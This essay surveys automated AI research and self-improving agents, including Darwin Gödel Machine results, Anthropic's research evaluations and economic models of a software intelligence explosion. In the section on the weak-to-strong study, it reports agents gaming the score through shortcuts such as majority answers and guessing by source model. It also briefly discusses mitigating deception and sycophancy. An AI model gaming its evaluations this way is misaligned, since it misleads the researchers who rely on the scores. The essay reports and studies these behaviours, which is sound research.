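After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A sensible engineer might have made many of the changes. One let the agent view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and another had it make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

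Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made every modification, and its gains tapered off quickly. This gives some support to the proportionality premise in Good's argument, since the agents that had become better at coding were also better at improving coding agents. However, the experiment covered 80 rounds with one model and doesn't show whether the improved agents' gains would have continued.

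The improvements also carried over to a newer model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. Switching models did not improve the original agent's score.

People chose the language model, the benchmarks and the search procedure, including the archive and the rule for selecting parents. The system could not change any of them. The researchers left retraining the model for future work because it takes so much compute, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks even without it. The design also relies on the fact that improving a coding agent is itself a coding task.

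The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides its search by the merits of a whole branch of its family tree of agents. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a version of the loop that runs on a single chip. An agent edits one file containing the design of a small language model and its training procedure, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts unfamiliar text. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved and discards it otherwise. The fixed training time makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, and an agent can run about a hundred of them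 overnight.

Kahn (2026) recounts in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3 per cent. With all 20 changes, a somewhat larger model than the one it experimented on trained 11 per cent faster. That is encouraging because developers depend on small experiments to predict what will work in large ones, although both models were tiny compared with those of the leading companies.

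Karpathy's agent was tuning a different, much less capable model, so the results did not improve its own abilities. People wrote its instructions, prepared the data, and chose the score and the time limit. Some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that tune AI models automatically, mostly through random variation or evolutionary search. Karpathy replied that his agent writes whatever code it likes, learns from its earlier experiments and can search the internet. He expects every leading company to adopt the approach, though he concedes that it is much more complicated at full scale.

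### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic sorts the jobs its staff give Claude by difficulty. The hardest are problems where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such a job normally takes two to three days.

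Another copy of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes, and the mix of jobs changes over time, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact rate. Models also still fail in ways that such trends wouldn't lead one to expect. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, even though experienced researchers can complete them in hours or days.

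Rerunning an experiment somebody else designed is nearly a solved problem for AI. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and almost every time fifteen months later.

Improving an experiment is harder. As a standard test of this, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

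The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training. By contrast, AlphaEvolve reduced training time by 1 per cent on code already in use for Gemini, though it was an earlier system working on a single component. Anthropic's exercise is better evidence of the models' ability than of how much work is left for them to do. In eleven months, their results on the same task went from slightly below what a researcher achieves in about half a day to far above it.

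### Proposing ideas

The AI Scientist, which its makers described in *Nature* in March 2026, covers the whole research cycle, though at a modest standard. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept. The system came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally accept papers more readily than the conferences that host them. Passing review also shows only that a paper looks competent to reviewers, not that its ideas would help a company build a better model.

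A problem with a numerical score allows a more direct comparison between machine ideas and human ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used one from AI safety. People may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the researchers imitated this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. In the main version, the models had to tell which of two chatbot replies was the better. The weak model labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong. The challenge is to make the strong model perform as well as it would have with correct labels, using only the weak model's supervision. The score is:

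*gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result)*

Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent within five days. They worked in parallel, posted their findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. The work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000.

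The comparison somewhat favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adapting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. But the agents devised their own experiments, and several succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail. In preliminary tests, the agents often did worse when the researchers prescribed a detailed procedure.

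Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different research direction to start from. Another team of nine agents without these directions improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, because its members soon converged on a few approaches. Here Salvaggio was right to object that copies with the same training will settle on the same ideas. Providing nine starting points is not much work for a person, but it has to be someone who knows the field well enough to pick them.

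The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a version with mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On a version with computer programs, they sorted the programs by the AI model that wrote them and learned which models tended to be right. The researchers had tried to remove such shortcuts beforehand. They used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

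The result's main weakness is that it transferred poorly. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but a second one worked only on mathematics. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance rose by half a point, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they could have got more out of the method. They also think that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents worked with. This is a serious limitation for designing a successor, since an idea that works only on small models doesn't help improve a large one.

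Chen, Wen and Kirchner later studied a broader range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The strongest methods reduced the failures significantly and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic cautions that the tests are only stand-ins for real-world misbehaviour, and it has yet to study the approach properly on production-grade models.

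### Choosing the next step

In all of these studies, people decided what counted as success. Researchers also spend much of their day making smaller decisions, such as whether to pursue an odd result or which explanation to rule out first. Anthropic has tested machines on these decisions too.

One Anthropic test used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent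 of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, researchers would have to go wrong in more than roughly two-thirds of their decisions for Mythos Preview to beat them overall. That seems unlikely for professional researchers.

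The improvement between the two models is more informative, because both faced the same moments. With 129 cases, chance alone could move each figure by about eight points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. A Claude judge may also prefer the sort of suggestion that a Claude model makes, though the low score on the strong human choices suggests that this bias isn't overwhelming.

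A person had already decided that the crash or the poor score was worth investigating before the model made its choice, so even a perfect record on this test would not show that the model can choose research problems.

### Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

An AI company has far more ideas than chips to test them with, so someone must pick the promising ones to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this for safety research. The model sees 92 pairs of research proposals and has to identify which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred.

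Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, mostly to answer questions derived from real ones. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were very confident in and where the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77 per cent of the time.

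The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the labels, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Almost every model scored so close to 50 per cent that guessing could explain the result.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But the strongest models did not score well above 50 per cent, as they should have if research judgement had been improving in step with coding ability.

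There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When the proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that Fable had used very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might have changed the results for both the researchers and Fable.

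People also find the task hard. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before the discussions and filtering. The 77 per cent figure therefore describes a selection of clearer cases, and people do not have a reliable sense of taste that machines simply lack.

The labels also record what experts preferred, which may differ from what would have worked. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. Such predictions can be checked by running the experiment. *TastyBench* used another substitute for quality, how quickly a paper gathers citations. Leading models predicted this poorly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

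### Why easily checked work comes first

Machines have advanced furthest where a computer can check quickly and cheaply whether an attempt succeeded. One reason is that post-training relies heavily on automatic checks. Without them, developers have to rely on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or on another model, which may make the same mistakes as the one being trained.

Quick checks also matter when the finished model does research. Karpathy's agent threw away about 97 per cent of its attempts, which hardly mattered because each took five minutes on a single chip. He argues that agents can work this way on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a quicker stand-in, such as training a smaller model. An agent with the same success rate would be close to useless if every attempt needed a month of training.

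Much of AI research meets this condition, which is one reason Chan and colleagues think it may well be automated before most other work. The research happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. Efficiency gains are especially convenient because timing the code and running its tests shows whether a change worked.

It may take months of work and a large training run to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced. A company makes few such choices in a year, probably too few to train a model on directly. People can break a vague problem into parts that a computer can score, but doing so also takes judgement. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in the evaluations.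 Their own agents found shortcuts, which suggests this will be hard.

### The dispute over research judgement

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. It cites the rise from 51 to 64 per cent in choosing next steps as early evidence that the same is happening with research. But Anthropic also says it is unclear whether present training methods can produce this kind of judgement, and that if they can't, further progress may take a new idea on the scale of the transformer.

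Researchers outside Anthropic are also divided. Schlak (2026) interviewed several of them for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, compares self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor but about to improve rapidly. He thinks solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such systems, so he has a financial interest in being right. Schmidhuber also expects the remaining barriers to be overcome.

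Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, is less sure. He points out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that no present model could break the single instruction to build a superintelligence into useful smaller tasks. He considers verification "the real gap", because if a system can't evaluate what it has made, the loop may stop after its first round. Yang was about to start work at OpenAI when he said this.

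Yang's point about verification applies more to open-ended work than to the systems described above, which verify their changes well because people gave them a score. His point about goals is harder to answer. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes several observers who raised it in reply to Anthropic, noting the large gap between agents that code on request and agents that organise, direct and evaluate the whole effort.

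The evidence so far suggests that judgement involves several skills, and that machines can acquire some without the others. Models seem to be improving at small decisions about what to try next, which can be checked within hours. Judgements of whole proposals take longer to check, and most models still do little better than guessing at them. Training on the results of experiments may gradually extend the range of decisions that models can make well. Whether they will learn to choose a research programme well is an open question, which a test with 92 pairs of proposals cannot settle.

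AI research might still accelerate a lot even if people keep a lasting advantage. Anthropic argues that great new ideas in AI are years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does nearly all of that work, a researcher setting directions all day can steer much more of it than before. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark writes that the "true question" is when machines can effectively propose their own research directions, because proposing directions was the only meaningful role left for people in the weak-supervisor study.

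The quality of those directions also affects how useful the faster work is. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. Agents can make up for mediocre taste by testing more ideas, as Karpathy's did, but only while each test takes little computing power. When testing an idea requires a large training run, a company has to choose well, and for now it mostly relies on people to do so.

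## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

If machines could do every step of AI research, including choosing the problems, progress would speed up only if the AI workforce grew faster than ideas became harder to find. Economists have studied the growing difficulty of research for decades, and most forecasts of what would follow full automation start from one of their equations.

### The Jones equation

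The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI, with ^ meaning "to the power of", it reads:

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *dA/dt* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

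The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30 per cent. A company therefore has to keep hiring to hold growth steady.

Growth is steady when λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, which means that efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as labour. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, *r*. If *r* is 2, each doubling of research labour produces two doublings of efficiency. As long as growth has been fairly steady, researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of labour.

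### Letting AI supply the labour

After full automation, the number of researchers depends on the software itself. Let *C* be the compute that a company uses to run AI researchers, and suppose it adds no more chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *L = C × A*. Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

*dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β*

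The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β. Equivalently, *p* is greater than 1 and, since β is positive, so is *r*. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and doubling that research effort produces *r* further doublings of efficiency. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency provides more than enough research effort for the next.

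The amount of compute affects the pace of progress, but not whether it speeds up or slows down over time. With λ at 0.6, a company with twice the chips goes through each doubling about one and a half times as fast.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes *r* for the exponent called *p* here. This exponent is easy to confuse with the different quantity that other authors call *r*, because both have their threshold at 1. But an *r* of 1.2 in their sense can go with a *p* of only 1.1.

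### Two examples close to the threshold

In this example, a company's first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months, and each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, β is 0.5 in both columns and only λ differs.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| *p* | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.07 times |
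| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 7.5 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 30 months | 56 months |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 45 months | 167 months |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 60 months, so the curve has a mathematical singularity at that date. The second column has no such date, and progress steadily slows.

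The two companies would be hard to tell apart at first. After a year, efficiency would have risen about ninefold in one and sevenfold in the other. Whether *r* is above or below 1 determines what happens eventually, but the length of the first doubling matters more for the first year or two. Even when each doubling takes longer than the last, progress can be fast if the first doubling is short. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, yet efficiency rises about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

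Whether growth reaches a singularity also depends on the equation's form. Jones raised *A* to a constant power for convenience, and Ord shows that other forms give different results. If *dA/dt* equals *A* times the logarithm of *A*, for instance, growth accelerates forever without a singularity. No data on AI research could distinguish this form from a power slightly above 1. Evidence that *r* exceeds 1 therefore supports accelerating progress much more strongly than it supports a singularity.

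### Estimates from other industries

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists estimated *r* for the American economy in 2020. They got about 0.32, and researchers at Epoch AI who repeated the calculation got about 0.25, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. At 0.32, research effort has to rise almost ninefold each time productivity doubles to keep growth steady. If AI research were like the economy as a whole, automating it would bring a burst of progress that soon faded.

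For computer chips, by contrast, output has grown much faster than research effort. The effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, the figure Thorstad used against Bostrom, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. That is about 21 doublings of output for just over four doublings of effort, so *r*, the ratio of the two, is about 5. Forethought gives similar values of *r* for computing power per dollar, about 7 historically and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both may be too high.

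So ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays far above 1. The speed at which returns diminish in AI software is what matters, and figures for chips or the whole economy can't replace a direct estimate of it.

### Estimates from software

Most later work relies on estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's play. The researchers converted these gains into savings in computing time and measured effort by the number of tests. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

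They also studied four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together), and linear programming (finding the best way to divide up limited resources). For each field, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. They began with a wide range of plausible values for *r* and narrowed it using that single data point.

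| Field | What "efficiency" refers to | Central estimate of *r* | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of training experience | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | Running time | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | Running time | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 |

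All but one of these ranges include 1. Choosing a single number means deciding which field to trust most. Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess because it has the best data, and regards the result as weak evidence against a software explosion. Forethought puts the most weight on computer vision because it is closest to modern AI, and regards the result as evidence in favour. Both reasons are sensible, but the question remains open because chess is less like modern AI and the estimate for computer vision is imprecise.

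The chess figure is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, an idea that owed much to research outside computer chess. A count of Stockfish tests leaves that research out. Erdil and colleagues describe the general problem that a narrow measure of effort misses help from neighbouring fields, while a broad one includes people whose work made no difference. In a new field, narrow measures tend to grow much faster than broad ones, so the choice can change the estimate of *r* considerably.

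One suggested minimum test for any measure of research effort is that it should explain past progress better than a model in which λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect. Often no available measure passes, because the historical record is too short and too smooth to show how much the research contributed.

### Adjusting the estimates for modern AI

Later authors have mostly adjusted these numbers rather than collected new ones. Forethought first raises the best guess for *r* to between 1 and 4, because published studies of efficiency leave out two kinds of progress. Developers improve finished models through better post-training, prompting and tools, and new models can do things that older ones could not do at any price. Forethought then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past software improvements came while researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.

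Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the adjustments one at a time, which shows how much each of them matters:

- Computer vision gives a starting value of 1.4.
- Doubling training efficiency also makes models more capable, which they judge to be worth as much as two doublings in the number of AI researchers. This raises *r* to 2.8.
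- Improvements after the main training run raise it to about 4.
- Without a growing supply of compute for experiments, it falls to about 3.
- Researchers would no longer have new sizes of computer to exploit, each with its own easy discoveries. This lowers it to 1.7.
- Returns will probably have worsened by 2030, which lowers it to 1.2.

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large corrections in opposite directions happen to cancel. The doubling in the second step is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the chain would end at 0.6. To reflect the uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which puts a little under 60 per cent above 1. Their conclusion that progress would probably accelerate comes directly from that range.

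Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked again at vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to labour as between 1.2 and 1.9. One of the three 90 per cent ranges lies entirely above 1, though only just, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. When Ho and Whitfill allowed for the compute that experiments need, the returns fell about threefold, to below 1.

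Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. They assume that efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, its recent rate, and average the estimates for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the last, and within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

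The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, whereas Jones included λ because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Keeping the same *r* but lowering λ to 0.6 lengthens the year and a half to about three years. Researchers can tell from *r* that progress would accelerate, but how quickly it would accelerate depends on the difference between λ and β, which they know even less about.

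### How large the explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling on efficiency to the model. They assume *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

They place the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated research system. Part of this estimate comes from comparing AI with the human brain. They estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning and assume that the AI system would need about 10^28 to train, so matching the brain would improve efficiency ten-thousandfold. They add further gains because AI could have better teaching material than any person and learning methods that no brain could use. They call this part of the estimate guesswork, and it could easily be wrong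 by several factors of ten.

The model also includes a sudden speed-up at full automation. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, all thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but much of it would be duplicated or held up by a shortage of compute for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers and simple calculations suggest that software would improve 10 to 28 times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden choose a more cautious middle value of 8, within a range from 2 to 32.

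They ran many simulations with different values, holding compute fixed, and found about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of ten years of progress. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress.

The 60 per cent figure depends more on the initial speed-up than on *r*. A sixfold speed-up that held steady for a year would be enough, and about 60 per cent of the assumed range for the initial speed-up lies above six. A dramatic year could therefore happen even if *r* is below 1, but there is little reason to expect one without a large initial speed-up, even if *r* is 1.2. Feedback between AI systems matters more for the ten-year result.

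### A loop that is only partly automated

The software-only model starts after people have stopped doing the research. Cunningham and colleagues built a more general model that also applies while people still do some of the work. In it, higher efficiency makes AI models more capable, which adds to research effort and raises efficiency further.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes models 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to research effort. Then a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 0.6 per cent to research effort. An elasticity close to zero makes the product small, even if the others are large.

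Efficiency also affects its own growth directly, because ideas become harder to find. After combining the two effects, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

*r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1*

In the example, an *r* of 1.2 gives 0.72, which is below 1, so progress would not keep accelerating without outside help. In the special case of the software-only model, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 1 per cent to the AI workforce, which does all the research. The two elasticities therefore multiply to 1, and the condition becomes *r* > 1.

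Researchers can use this framework to try to measure the strength of the loop in today's companies. If *r* is 2, the loop passes the threshold once a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds more than half a per cent to research effort, which could happen well before full automation. If *r* is 0.8, replacing every human researcher with an AI one is not enough to pass the threshold, unless the AI researchers' greater ability adds more to research effort than extra copies alone would.

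The model covers the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to economic loops, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data.

### Fifteen per cent per point

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at about 1, because efficiency, staff and chips have all been growing roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

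With *r* at 1, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by more than 1 per cent to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. That is about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI tools helped engineers at all. In a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have multiplied output more than ninefold.

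Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to argue that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers get done. A gain of exactly twofold would be about 4 per cent a point. Labour is also only one input to research, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller than on people's own tasks. These corrections all push the result further below the threshold.

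Other uncertainties could push the rate over the threshold. The 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19 per cent. This split is invented, but it shows how an average over about sixteen months could hide a loop that had already become strong enough to pass the threshold.

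The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The highest, tenfold a year, covers every stage of developing a model. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the main training of the largest models raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. Inputs may also have started growing faster, which would mean a lower *r* and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

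Given the central figures, it is reasonable to conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. But this offers little reassurance, because replacing one published estimate with another is enough to reverse the conclusion.

### From human researchers to millions of copies

All of these estimates of *r* come from research led by people, in fields where the number of researchers grew gradually. After full automation, the workforce could grow far beyond anything in the data. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. It has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and models produce around half a million tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate holds only if an AI researcher at the level of a human expert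 would need no more computing power than today's models.

Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If that workforce grew ten-thousandfold, the Jones equation would make progress 250 times as fast with λ at 0.6, but only 40 times as fast with λ at 0.4. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether λ stays constant over such a large increase, and some research has to happen in sequence however many workers are available.

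AI researchers may also duplicate effort more than people do. In the weak-supervisor experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents without separate starting points soon converged on a few ideas. Twenty million copies of one model could waste a great deal of work this way, which would lower λ. But the copies can also share results and code much faster than people can. Figures from human research are of very little help in judging which effect would be larger.

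### More workers or better ones

Another difficulty with the step *L = C × A* is that *A* has to measure how efficiently a company can run an AI researcher, since that determines how many it can have, but the studies of vision measure how efficiently a company can train a model. The two kinds of efficiency often improve together, but nobody has estimated the returns to research for both in leading AI systems.

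Chan and colleagues show that the equation still works with training efficiency if the usefulness of the AI workforce rises in proportion to it, an assumption they call questionable. A company that halves the cost of training can build a more capable model for the same money, but someone then has to estimate how many ordinary researchers the improvement is worth. Davidson and Houlden do this with their adjustment from 1.4 to 2.8, which nobody has tested on real AI research.

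In the software-only model, AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, so Ord says it describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He sees the model as something of a lower bound, because a real company could also make its AI researchers more intelligent and would presumably choose the best combination of numbers and intelligence. Chan and colleagues similarly note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability could be worth far more than the model allows.

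This argument supports a higher estimate only if research produces the right kind of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI systems could get much better at making training cheaper, and efficiency gains could accelerate, while progress in medicine or management stayed slow. But if the systems lack research judgement, a large rise in efficiency may produce many more agents that are good at coding and no better at deciding what to work on.

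Better measurements would help with several of these problems. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. They found almost no public data on spending to run AI systems, even though this is the part of the budget that pays for AIs to do research.

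## Limits set by computing power, data and money

A company that automated its research would have far more researchers but no more chips. Testing an idea usually means training a model, which needs the same computing power whether the idea came from a person or a machine. If a company already has more ideas than it can test, a million extra researchers thinking at high speed might do little except add to the untested ideas.

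### When every idea needs an experiment

How much the extra researchers would help depends on how well labour can replace experiments. A very good researcher might learn from one experiment what a mediocre one learns from five. Economists have formulas for combining two inputs like these, and the choice of formula greatly affects the predicted benefit to, for example, a company that gets ten times the research labour but no more compute for experiments.

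In the Cobb-Douglas formula, labour and compute substitute for each other moderately. With equal shares, research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute, so ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 3.2 times the output. Each further tenfold rise in labour multiplies output by about 3.2 again, with no upper limit on output.

If labour and compute are strong complements, each is of little use without the other. One way to represent this is the harmonic mean with equal weights:

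*output = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)*

If both inputs start at 1 and only labour increases, ten times the labour gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8 times the output. A million times the labour gives slightly less than twice the output, which is the upper limit.

Many cases fall in between. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other, and lower values mean a tighter limit. The figures below show research output as a multiple of its starting level, with compute fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

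| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
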